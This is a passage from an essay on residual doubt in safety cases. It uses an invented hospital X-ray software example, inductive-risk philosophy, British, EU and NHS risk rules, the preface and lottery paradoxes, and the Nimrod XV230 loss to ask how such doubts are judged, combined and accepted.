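Ordinary practice also has weaknesses. One method in the NASA study judges a list of hazards partly by four questions, including whether a different person checked the list and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine that one engineer writes the list and another checks it, and that both have a long record of incompetence. The answer to all four questions would still be a confident yes, because a record of incompetence counts as information on competence. The method turns the answers into a number,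 but a checklist without numbers would fail in the same way.

Verbal methods need evidence too. There is no record showing that systems have fewer accidents when their safety cases do well on the confidence argument or the count of doubts. Graydon and Holloway answer that when people know equally little about a verbal method and a numerical one, the numerical one is more dangerous because it looks more precise.

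### Challenger and the Bay of Pigs

Bloomfield and Rushby give two historical examples, one on each side of this dispute. In the Challenger case, managers trusted numerical estimates over the engineers' worries about the O-rings. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. On the evening before the launch, managers asked Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, to quantify his concerns. He later testified that he could not, because he had no data.

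This is the sceptics' best historical example, since the engineers lost the argument partly because they had no number for their well-founded doubt. But the managers had not calculated their figure carefully, and a simple count of earlier flights would have supported the engineers. The commission found O-ring damage on all four flights with the coldest joints and on only three of the 20 warmer flights. The people arguing that evening had compared only the flights with damage, and so missed the pattern.

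Before the Bay of Pigs landing, military planners advised President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase reportedly meant odds of about three to one against, but others took it as encouragement. A number would have helped, because 25% is hard to mistake for good odds. Kennedy would still have needed the planners' reasons in words to know what the estimate was based on.

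Neither story can show how often numbers or words mislead, because people retell only the decisions that ended badly. In both, the person deciding received a rating without the grounds for it. A confidence argument would have supplied those grounds, and the planners could have put their 25% at the top of it.

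## The view that those who run the system and those exposed to it must decide

Even if the planners had told Kennedy that they gave the landing a 25% chance of success, and why, he would still have had to decide whether those odds justified the attempt. That depended on how much harm failure would do and who would suffer it.

People who hold this view think analysts can describe a residual doubt in a safety case, grade it or calculate its effect, but the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) and the people exposed to the risk must decide whether to accept the doubt. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, calls the acceptability of risk a social notion, not a technical one. He wants assessors to ask to whom a risk is acceptable, and given what else. Bloomfield and Rushby, who put soundness first, also ask to whom a risk is tolerable and in what circumstances.

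### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the underlying argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

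Some simple arithmetic shows how this affects the hospital. Let d be the doubt about whether the software is reliable enough, A the harm from using it if it isn't, and B the harm from refusing it if it is. Using the software does less expected harm than refusing it if

d × A < (1 − d) × B, or d < B / (A + B)

Suppose the doubt is 10%, the upper limit the hospital's assessors calculated. A manager who thinks A is four times as bad as B can tolerate up to 20% doubt, so she would use the software. A patient who thinks A is 19 times as bad can tolerate only 5%, so he would refuse it. They agree about the evidence, and testing more X-rays would not show which of them has weighed the harms correctly.

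B is not zero, because without the software some patients with a collapsed lung would wait longer. An assessor who demands more evidence is less likely to accept an unsafe system but more likely to reject a safe one.

The same choice can be hidden in a technical requirement. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite system that looks for wildfires. It has to identify 95% of the active fires it passes over and give no more false alerts than the current service, which averages 52 a month. A missed fire can spread before crews arrive, and a false alert can draw them away from a real one, so whoever set those limits was also deciding how to balance the two harms.

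### Can assessors leave the values to others?

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. People can then use one report for many decisions. If the hospital's assessors reported a 10% doubt, a hospital with a longer queue could use that figure and decide differently.

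Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have come true 19 times out of 20. People can check a forecaster's record, but a new kind of AI system has no long record of safety cases that proved right or wrong.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability also accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is right. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that a person can be 90% confident in a claim without accepting any further claim about that confidence.

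Heather Douglas raised a more practical difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She looked at studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and reached different conclusions about the tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who counts these as tumours is less likely to miss a danger but more likely to raise a false alarm. Pathologists make this choice before anyone calculates a probability.

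The hospital could face the same problem. Suppose it had 43 portable films but left out three because the rim of air was so thin that radiologists disagreed about whether the lung had collapsed. If the software missed all three, including them would change the result from no misses in 40, with an upper bound of 7.2%, to three misses in 43, with an upper bound of about 17%. A decision-maker given only the 7.2% figure would not know that someone had already made part of her decision by excluding those films.

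Assurance 2.0 involves a similar choice. Barrett and colleagues found that the method leaves its users to set the threshold for treating a premise as true, as well as the overall confidence that a system needs. They note that even 95% might be far too low for a high-risk system.

Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth trying. The hospital can write down its rule for borderline films before the test and report the result with those films counted each way. The assessors will still have made value judgements, but others will be able to see them and object.

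### Limits on risk in Britain

Regulators and standards bodies have had to turn these judgements into rules. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), sorts risks into three bands according to one person's chance of being killed in a year:

| Band | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
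| Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

The figures are guides, not legal limits. The stricter figure for the public reflects a value judgement that people who have a risk imposed on them deserve more protection than people paid to work with it.

In the middle band, the operator must reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Under a 1949 Court of Appeal decision about a death in a coal mine, an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being killed by it in a year. A measure that halves this risk would prevent one death every 40 years on average. HSE's 2001 benchmark valued preventing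 a death at about £1 million, so the measure is worth about £25,000 a year. The operator would have to pay for it if it cost £30,000 a year, but not if it cost £1 million a year.

Doubt about the argument can change which band a risk belongs in. Suppose an operator estimates a neighbour's annual risk at 1 in 200,000, well inside the middle band. The operator is only 90% confident in the argument for that figure, and if the argument is wrong, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Averaging the two risks, weighted by that confidence, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for overall risk, gives about 1 in 9,600, which is in the unacceptable band.

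HSE advises decision-makers to pay more attention to the possible consequences when the likelihood is hard to estimate, but it does not say how confident an operator must be in the safety argument. The proposal after Sizewell B that operators should be "as confident as reasonably practicable" would have added such a requirement.

### Residual risk in the EU AI Act and ISO 14971

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must reduce them until it judges both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it chose beforehand, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people.

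The Act sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. Under an amendment that came into force in July 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

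Medical device manufacturers already follow a similar procedure under the international standard ISO 14971. Senior management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The manufacturer assesses the risk that remains from each hazard, then weighs the overall residual risk against the device's medical benefits. If the overall risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must tell users about significant residual risks. If not, it can add safeguards, change the device or narrow its intended use.

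Both texts address risk directly and doubt only indirectly. Article 9's tests produce evidence, but a provider does not have to state its confidence in the argument built on that evidence. ISO 14971 goes slightly further, because a manufacturer that can't estimate how likely a harm is must list the possible consequences and take them into account. So the hospital's supplier could not ignore portable films just because it had too few to calculate a miss rate. But it could reach a verdict of "acceptable" whether it had 300 films or 40.

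Under both, the company that makes the product also decides whether its remaining risk is acceptable, although an outside body may check its work.

### Why the hospital needs its own case

Bloomfield and Rushby note that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. Hazards arise when a system interacts with its surroundings, so nobody can assess the software without knowing which aircraft it will fly in. General-purpose AI models are even harder to assess, because their developers don't know where customers will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds a particular application has to analyse its hazards. For nuclear plants, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) likewise recommends looking at the whole system, including its operators, before the AI component.

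Suppose the supplier of the X-ray software accepts the doubt about portable films because a missed patient waits only six minutes longer. That may be true in a large hospital with radiologists on duty all night. In a smaller one, the radiologist might be at home and come in only when the software flags a film, so a patient with a collapsed lung that the software missed could wait until morning. The smaller hospital therefore can't rely on the supplier's reason for accepting the doubt, even though the software and its miss rate are the same in both hospitals.

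Staff also work in ways that a supplier may not expect. Habli and colleagues discuss a study of how intensive care nurses give drugs through a drip. The written procedure requires a prescription first, but in an emergency a doctor may ask a nurse to start the drug, then write the prescription once it is running. An AI system that required an electronic prescription before proceeding would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

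Two standards from England's National Health Service (NHS) reflect this division. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both parties have to manage clinical risks and write their own safety cases. A hospital can ask for the manufacturer's safety case report, which lists the known risks and the controls left to the hospital. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the hospital then has to identify the risks in its own setting and reduce them to an acceptable level. If the manufacturer's case assumes that a radiologist reads every X-ray, the hospital has to make sure that one does.

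The current versions of the standards date from 2018. NHS England acknowledges in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they don't adequately cover the new risks of AI. In 11 focus groups held in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers all wanted the standards to stay mandatory but thought enforcement was too weak. For now, health bodies only have to "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from software suppliers. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026.

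Many NHS organisations don't do this work. Researchers sent them freedom of information requests asking which digital technologies they used and whether these met the two standards. According to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*, 178 organisations supplied data on 14,747 deployments, about 70% of which had no documented safety assurance. Healthcare in Europe reports that only 17% had full assurance. Without this documentation, nobody can show who accepted a product's remaining risks or why, even if the product is safe.

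Even a conscientious hospital may struggle to estimate how likely harm is. Habli notes that organisations using general-purpose AI often lack enough access to the model and its training data to do so. The hospital can partly make up for this by testing the software on its own X-rays. If it can neither test the software nor see the supplier's evidence, it has no basis for a safety case of its own.

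### Who benefits and who bears the risk

A hospital could meet every standard above and still give most of the benefit to one group of patients and most of the risk to another. Habli and colleagues designed the BIG argument partly to expose such cases. BIG stands for balanced (between safety and other values), integrated (across technical and social questions) and grounded (in established safety engineering).

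The top-level argument is ethical. Below it, a second argument covers the whole system in its setting, and a third covers the AI model. The ethical argument draws on four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Its main claim is that the benefits, the tolerable residual risks and any tolerable limits on autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected.

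To support this claim, the people making the case first show that the system does good, causes no unjustified harm and doesn't unduly restrict anyone. They then consider these effects together and justify the trade-offs. They also have to show that no group faces an unacceptable combination of effects, such as risk without benefit, and that the system doesn't worsen existing inequalities.

This can change how a cautious decision looks. One of the hospital's options was to use the software only on films from its fixed scanners, which removes the doubt about portable films from the safety case. But films from portable scanners would stay in the same queue, and the software would move other patients' films ahead of them without ever moving them forward. Patients who need portable scanners, who are often the most seriously ill, would wait longer and get no benefit.

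On the invented figures used earlier, even with a miss rate of 7.2%, the software would move about 56 of the year's 60 portable films showing a collapsed lung to the front of the queue, and only four would wait longer. If the hospital leaves portable films out, all 60 may wait slightly longer. Leaving them out involves less doubt but is worse for these patients, unless flags on the other films lead ward doctors to stop phoning the radiologist. The hospital could avoid the problem by having radiologists read all portable films first.

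Some people can also face more doubt than others even when their expected risk is the same. An AI model often does badly on rare diseases because, as Habli observes, there is little knowledge or experience of them to draw on. Two groups of patients might have the same estimated miss rate, one based on 3,000 films and the other on 40. The true rate is more likely to be much higher than estimated for the second group, but comparing the two estimates would not reveal this.

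The BIG argument lets people raise these questions but doesn't provide a measure of fairness. For trade-offs, Habli and colleagues suggest "reflective equilibrium", a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Different people can do this honestly and reach different conclusions. Habli and colleagues also admit that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into engineering requirements. An argument about fairness is only as good as the process behind it, because a supplier could write a persuasive one without speaking to any patients.

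### What people exposed to the risk can ask for

Interest holders can fairly ask to know about the doubts that affect them. The hospital has the right to request a manufacturer's safety report, and the warnings under ISO 14971 go mainly to whoever uses the device. Neither document is much use to a patient, but a short notice could help her: "We don't yet know how well this software works on X-rays taken at the bedside. It may miss up to 7 in 100 collapsed lungs. A radiologist checks every X-ray."

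Affected people can also ask to be consulted before the system starts operating. Habli wants them, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, to take part in decisions about risk. Patients arriving by ambulance are in no position to discuss software, so the hospital would have to consult former patients or a patients' group in advance. The ward doctors should take part too, because they know whether they would stop phoning the radiologist.

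People can have a say in the decision without each being able to block the software. If any one person could block it, patients who would benefit could lose out because of a small objection. Consultation can also favour people with time and strong opinions. The patients who would benefit are easy to overlook because nobody knows yet whose lung will collapse.

Somebody should be answerable for the decision. The policy at RDaSH, an NHS trust in the north of England, is that the chief executive or the director of health informatics authorises a new system and accepts any remaining clinical risk "on behalf of the organisation". This identifies who decides, but accepting a risk for the organisation is different from accepting it for the patients who will bear it. A good record would also state which patients are affected and how the hospital consulted them.

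Responsibility is harder to assign when a harm has causes on both sides, such as a weak model and an understaffed night shift. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that in September 2026 a British commission on AI in healthcare called for clear responsibilities over a product's whole life, including arrangements for liability. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the medical devices regulator has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, but this does not change the law yet.

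Finally, people who are harmed need a way to get redress. A safety case that records the accepted doubt would help an injured patient find out what the hospital knew. For the same reason, a hospital's lawyers might prefer to leave the doubt out. A court or regulator could counter this incentive by treating an honest, well-reasoned record as evidence of care and the omission of an obvious doubt as evidence of carelessness.

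### Cost, expertise and trade secrets

All this takes money and time. The NHS organisations that supplied data had about 83 digital technologies each, and no hospital could hold a public consultation on every one. NHS England's focus groups widely supported requirements that vary with the level of risk, similar to the classes for medical devices. A booking system might need only a short checklist, leaving more time for software that affects how quickly patients get treatment. Hospitals that use the same product could also share part of the work, with each examining only its local differences.

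Another objection is that most people can't assess a technical argument. Regulators may find it difficult too. Barrett and colleagues cite a workshop where British regulators reported a shortage of AI specialists, and a statistic that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States go to work for the government.

However, parts of the decision whether to accept a doubt don't require this expertise. Patients can say whether a six-minute delay matters to them without understanding neural networks. But somebody independent has to confirm for them that six minutes is a fair estimate, and somebody has to pay for that person's time.

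Suppliers may also refuse to disclose their doubts because competitors could learn from the disclosure. The hospital needs to know which patients the supplier tested the program on, what the results were, which doubts the supplier accepted and which safeguards it assumes. It rarely needs the most valuable secrets, such as the program's code. If some of what the hospital needs is confidential, an independent assessor can read that material under a confidentiality agreement and publish her conclusions.

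Secrecy is easier to defend when disclosure would create a risk. If the developer of an AI model explained publicly how its monitoring might miss a cyberattack, attackers could use the explanation. The developer could give the details to a regulator and tell the public only that the doubt exists and who has reviewed it. The public then has to rely on the regulator, which makes the shortage of specialists more serious.

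### Showing doubt to an executive

The person who decides may have only a few minutes and no technical training. Bloomfield and Rushby list poor communication with the public and other interest holders as one of the three main ways AI assurance could fail. Barrett and colleagues propose a diagram for executives with separate ratings for evidence quality, argument quality, degree of scientific agreement and numerical confidence. A short text would explain the ratings, and the assessor's signed judgement could go with it.

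In their example, numerical confidence is low, which they expect to be realistic for a cyber safety case. They think this would rightly lead the executive to ask questions. Separate ratings are better here than a single score, which could hide the low figure. But the other three ratings are not independent, because according to Barrett and colleagues, a case that passes Assurance 2.0's test of soundness will have robust evidence, a sound argument and scientific agreement. An executive might see three good ratings and one bad one without realising that the three good ones largely reflect the same judgement.

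They also want the diagram's terms defined. "Unacceptable risk" might mean that the chance of losing a given amount of money or number of lives is above a stated level. They suggest including a curve of how likely each level of harm is, where the figures exist, because "a 10% risk" doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes could be. Their own analysis could not produce such a curve for the cyber example.

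Barrett and colleagues recommend stating how often a harm will happen ("this will happen 10% of the time") instead of how often it won't ("this won't happen 90% of the time"). They cite medical evidence that patients are more likely to accept a drug when they hear the chance of having no side effects. By this advice, the hospital's manager should hear that the software may miss 7 in 100 collapsed lungs, not that it finds at least 93.

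Negative wording encourages caution, but refusing the software can also harm patients. If the manager hears only about the collapsed lungs the software would miss, she may overlook the patients who would wait longer without it. A fairer summary would describe the harm from both choices in the same form, such as the number of patients with a collapsed lung who would wait more than an hour. Barrett and colleagues discuss only how to communicate risk, although they recognise that the decision also depends on the benefits.

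Barrett and colleagues say that developers should test visual summaries before relying on them, using randomised trials with different audiences, focus groups or usability studies. They add that the people who designed a summary should stay out of the feedback rounds. They report no such test of their own diagram, so we don't know whether executives would understand it or make better decisions with it. A trial could give some executives the diagram and others a plain written summary, include some cases with a serious hidden weakness, and count how many in each group noticed it.

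## Can small doubts be accepted one at a time?

Reviewers usually examine residual doubts one at a time, but an executive who approves a system accepts them all together, and a large safety case may contain hundreds. The views described so far differ on whether the whole set is acceptable if each doubt is small and the reviewers judged each one correctly. Philosophers have studied the same problem since the 1960s through two paradoxes, one about books and one about lotteries.

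### An error somewhere in the book

In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) quotes a mathematics textbook whose author takes the blame for the errors "to be found herein". The author presumably believed every statement in the book, yet he also believed that some were wrong. Readers had probably found mistakes in his earlier work, so he had good reason to expect more. His beliefs can't all be true, because if every statement is correct, his belief that some are wrong is false. But none of them is unreasonable on its own.

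Suppose a book contains 1,000 statements, the author is 99.9% sure of each, and any errors are independent. The chance that the book has no errors is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. So the author should think the book probably contains a mistake, even though she is almost certain of each statement.

In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, published in 1961, a fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. Each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, which seems high enough to believe that it will lose. Anyone who combines these beliefs must conclude that no ticket will win, but one has to.

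In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven describes the conflict as being between three principles that all look plausible. People may believe a claim if its probability is above a high threshold, they may combine any two claims they rationally believe, and they may not believe a contradiction.

Assurance 2.0 relies on something close to the first two principles. Assessors treat well-supported premises as true and then combine them. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, calls this reasoning "quick and dirty". He accepts that it is attractive when people can't keep track of probabilities, but objects that it leads back to the lottery paradox.

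A safety case resembles the book more than the lottery, since nothing guarantees that one of its premises is false. But if developers dismiss 1,000 warnings about a program, and each dismissal has a 0.1% chance of hiding a serious bug, there is a 63% chance that they have missed at least one. They could record this in the case as a residual doubt, since Bloomfield and Rushby allow such doubts to cover general concerns that nobody can tie to a particular part of the argument. This doubt would need its own risk assessment, and at 63% it would pass only if a missed bug could do very little harm.

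### Responses to the paradoxes

Kyburg responded by giving up the rule that people may always combine the claims they accept. A complete ban on combining claims would make safety cases impossible, because almost every argument combines several. Makinson suggests treating combination as a "lossy" rule, meaning that each use can lose some probability, up to the limit given by the sum-of-doubts rule, which he traces back to George Boole in 1854. People can then combine a few very probable claims, but they have to keep track of the loss.

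Another response is to require more confidence in each premise, which works if the developers know how many premises the case will have. To keep the total doubt below 5%, they can allow at most 0.05% doubt in each premise of a case with 100 premises, and at most 0.005% in each of 1,000. Barrett and colleagues already needed about 99.3% confidence in each of only seven components. No fixed threshold short of certainty works for cases of every size, just as any such threshold fails for a lottery with enough tickets. Kyburg told people who demanded certainty that they would be left with almost no beliefs about the world.

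The remaining response treats acceptance as a decision, distinct from belief. An author can decide to publish her book without believing it is free of errors. Makinson considers three ways she could deal with the errors. She could stop believing there are any, which would be overconfident. She could remove statements until she was sure of the rest, which would leave a very short book. Or she could keep checking until finding another mistake would take too much effort. Makinson recommends this last option. The hospital faces the same choice when it decides whether to narrow its claim or test more portable films.

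Treating acceptance as a decision suits safety cases best, because operating a system exposes people to all the doubts at once. Reviewers can close 100 doubts one by one to organise their work, but the deployer still has to decide separately whether to accept the total. To do that, the deployer needs some estimate of the total, and therefore a rule like Makinson's for combining claims.

Makinson would tolerate a known contradiction among beliefs only when many beliefs are involved and removing the contradiction would have serious drawbacks. If a case has just three premises and its developers think one of them is probably false, they should find out which.

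### A hundred warnings and one reviewer

Suppose one reviewer dismisses 100 warnings from a static-analysis tool and, as before, each has a 0.1% chance of hiding a serious hazard. These doubts add up to 10%. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one warning hides a hazard is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, so the sum is nearly right.

But one person made all these decisions, so her mistakes may have a common cause. Say there is a 1% chance that she misunderstands how the program uses memory, and that each dismissal has a 10% chance of hiding a hazard if she does and no chance if she doesn't. Each dismissal still has a 1% × 10% = 0.1% chance of hiding a hazard, but the chance that at least one does is now only about 1%. In the most extreme case, she is either right about all 100 warnings or wrong about all of them, and that chance falls to 0.1%.

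The last column of this table concerns two particular warnings, one about the system's main controller and one about its backup:

| How the mistakes arise | At least one hazard | Two or more hazards | Hazards in both the controller and the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9.5% | 0.46% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From a possible misunderstanding | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| All together or not at all | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

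The average number of hidden hazards is 0.1 in every row. A common cause makes it less likely that there are any, but if there are, there are probably many. Independent mistakes are the most dangerous if one hazard is enough to cause an accident. But if both the controller and the backup must fail, the possible misunderstanding makes an accident 100 times as likely as independent mistakes would.

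In Bloomfield and Rushby's invented testing example, the common cause is a wrong specification. They suppose that the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is, the program has a 99% chance of being correct, and the test oracle, which decides whether a test result is right, has a 95% chance. If the specification is wrong, those chances fall to 50% and 2%. Overall, the program is faulty about 1.5% of the time and the oracle about 5.9% of the time. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives a 0.09% chance that both are faulty. The correct figure under their assumptions is 0.54%, about six times as high, because a wrong specification makes both faults more likely.

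A common cause also affects what developers should do after they discover a mistake. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, finding one hidden hazard doesn't change the 0.1% chance that each of her other 99 dismissals hides another. If they come from the possible misunderstanding, finding one hazard proves that she misunderstood, and the chance for each of the others rises to 10%. The developers should then expect about ten more hazards and reopen all her decisions on that subject.

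On the other hand, a common cause is easier to check for. Suppose a second reviewer rechecks 30 of the warnings. If the first reviewer had misunderstood the program, those 30 would include at least one hazard about 96% of the time. If the second reviewer finds none, the chance of a misunderstanding falls from 1% to about 0.04%, which makes all 100 dismissals more trustworthy. If mistakes were independent, the same check would settle only the 30 warnings it covered. The check is useful only if the second reviewer doesn't share the misunderstanding, so someone the first reviewer trained would be a poor choice.

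### Doubts that rely on each other

Two doubts can also do more harm together than either could alone. The hospital accepted its doubt about portable films because a radiologist reads every film, so a patient the software missed would wait only about six minutes longer. Suppose the hospital had also accepted a doubt about staffing, that on some nights one radiologist may have to cover two hospitals and look only at the films the software has flagged. The staffing doubt seems harmless if the software flags nearly every collapsed lung.

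The hospital judged each doubt small by assuming that the other safeguard would work. If both safeguards fail, a patient whose collapsed lung the software missed could wait until morning. The hospital expected up to about four missed collapses a year on portable films. If one film in ten arrives on a night when the radiologist is covering both hospitals, such a delay would happen about once every two or three years.

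When a safety case goes through hazards one by one, Bloomfield and Rushby want a side-claim that it considers them "both individually and in combination". Residual doubts need the same treatment. Bloomfield and Rushby's risk assessment already covers the worst possible consequence of each doubt, and a careful assessor would take the absent radiologist into account. But the assessor would have to know about the staffing problem, which might be described in a different part of the case, written by somebody else.

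A hundred doubts make 4,950 pairs, too many for most teams to examine. Developers could instead record which safeguard makes each accepted doubt tolerable. They would then need to look closely only at pairs where one doubt concerns the safeguard that makes the other tolerable.

### Caps, sums and overall judgements

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's four grades, developers limit how many minor doubts they accept in each class. This limit is easy to apply and doesn't require a probability for each doubt. But developers who accept ten doubts in each of ten classes have accepted a hundred, so somebody also has to set a limit for the whole case. Ten doubts with a common cause also count the same as ten unrelated ones, even if the related doubts affect both a controller and its backup.

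A summed probability covers every class at once, but it doesn't show common causes either. The sum for the reviewer's 100 warnings is 10% in every row of the table, although the actual chance of at least one hazard ranges from 0.1% to 9.5%. A developer who sees a high sum should therefore look for common causes before concluding that the system is too risky. She also shouldn't rely only on the chance of at least one hazard, because she could lower it by giving all the warnings to one reviewer, which might make the backup less useful.

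Doubts still add up when each claim states a probability, such as a failure rate. If assessors are 95% confident in each of ten such claims, their confidence that all ten are true could be as low as 50%. They also need to state their confidence in the combined claim.

A written confidence argument makes a reader more likely to notice that two doubts rely on each other, because it includes the reasons for accepting them. She could see that one entry depends on the radiologist and that, according to another, the radiologist may be away. However, a hundred entries that each end in "tolerable" don't show that the total doubt is tolerable. The people making the case would also have to judge the total and explain how they reached that judgement.

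The EU AI Act rightly tests whether the overall residual risk is acceptable, since people exposed to the system face all of its risks together. But the Act has no formula for combining the risks. A provider might infer that the overall risk is acceptable because each separate risk is, and the paradoxes show that this inference is unreliable.

The methods work better together. Developers can use the sum to judge whether the total doubt might matter, and the written reasons to find doubts that have a common cause or rely on the same safeguard. If the sum is tiny and no single failure could be catastrophic, a long search for connections between doubts may not be worth the effort. But when a system depends on a backup, developers should search for connections even if the sum is small.

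### Evidence from accidents and experiments

Some accidents involve several weaknesses that people had tolerated. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant's managers had shut down the refrigeration unit meant to keep the chemical cool. Workers had disconnected the flare tower for repairs, so it could not burn off the escaping gas. The scrubber, meant to neutralise the gas, could not have coped with such a large release. Each of these weaknesses mattered more because of the others.

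Bhopal shows that tolerated weaknesses can combine to cause a disaster, but not how often they do. Investigators study plants that had accidents, and many other plants may have run for years with several weaknesses and no disaster. Investigators also know which weaknesses turned out to matter, so the connections between them look more obvious than they did to the staff beforehand.

An experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 is better evidence about common causes. Students separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People working separately can therefore make related mistakes. The programmers were students working on one problem, so the result doesn't show how strongly the doubts in a real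 safety case are connected.

Better records could help settle this. For each accepted doubt, developers would record its estimated probability, which person or tool assessed it, which safeguard made it tolerable, and, later, whether it turned out to be real. If they had given 10,000 doubts a 0.1% chance each, about ten should prove real. If forty did, the estimates were probably too low. If ten did but one reviewer had assessed most of them, the estimates might be right on average while the doubts had a common cause.

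The records would have to cover systems that never had an accident as well as those that did. Developers would also need to choose some accepted doubts at random and investigate them fully, because a doubt that was wrongly accepted but has not yet caused harm looks just like one that was rightly accepted.

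## Does the list of doubts cover the doubts that matter?

Even perfect records of accepted doubts would leave out the ones that nobody wrote down. Suppose most of the hospital's 40 portable films showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and the software had learned to look for the tube. It would find the collapsed lung in all 40 films but miss it in new patients, who have no tube yet. The hospital's case would still list one small doubt about portable scanners, with an upper bound of 7.2%, but omit the larger problem.

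Bloomfield and Rushby propose searching for defeaters until no credible one remains. The disagreement is about how far to trust the result. A short list may mean that the system is safe or that nobody looked very hard, and the list can look the same in both cases. Grading the listed doubts, adding up their probabilities or explaining them in prose helps little if important ones are missing.

### The hazard that destroyed Nimrod XV230

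On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes and reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before the aircraft was lost. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* states that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. One of these was Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot pipe.

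At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) places the sign-off "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The ministry's team later reviewed the outstanding hazards itself and graded H73 "Tolerable".

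Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This argument from operating experience is weak because the aircraft and its use had changed. Engineers had added a section of hot duct in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The planes were ageing, and the RAF had flown them more heavily since the late 1990s. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people had come to regard as normal.

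### Doubts on file and doubts nobody raised

Anyone who read the safety case could have found the fatal hazard, H73. Under Assurance 2.0, nobody could have called the case sound while H73 was open, but grading it "Tolerable" would have restored the top claim. The ministry's team did, in outline, what the method requires, but its judgement was bad. Haddon-Cave calls the basis for that judgement "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

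H73 was arguably a flaw rather than a doubt, because more evidence about leaks would not have changed the design. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", Army Technology reported.

The list left out other problems. The fire broke out in a bay that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression, and the safety case did not address this. Haddon-Cave concludes that the fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling in the air, and that a careful safety case would have identified this danger too. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in writing the case, and few of them knew it existed.

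Someone who only read the reports could have asked why H73 was still open. The document didn't mention the missing fire suppression, so finding that gap required someone who knew the aircraft or who asked what would happen once a fire had started.

### A false assumption about isolation

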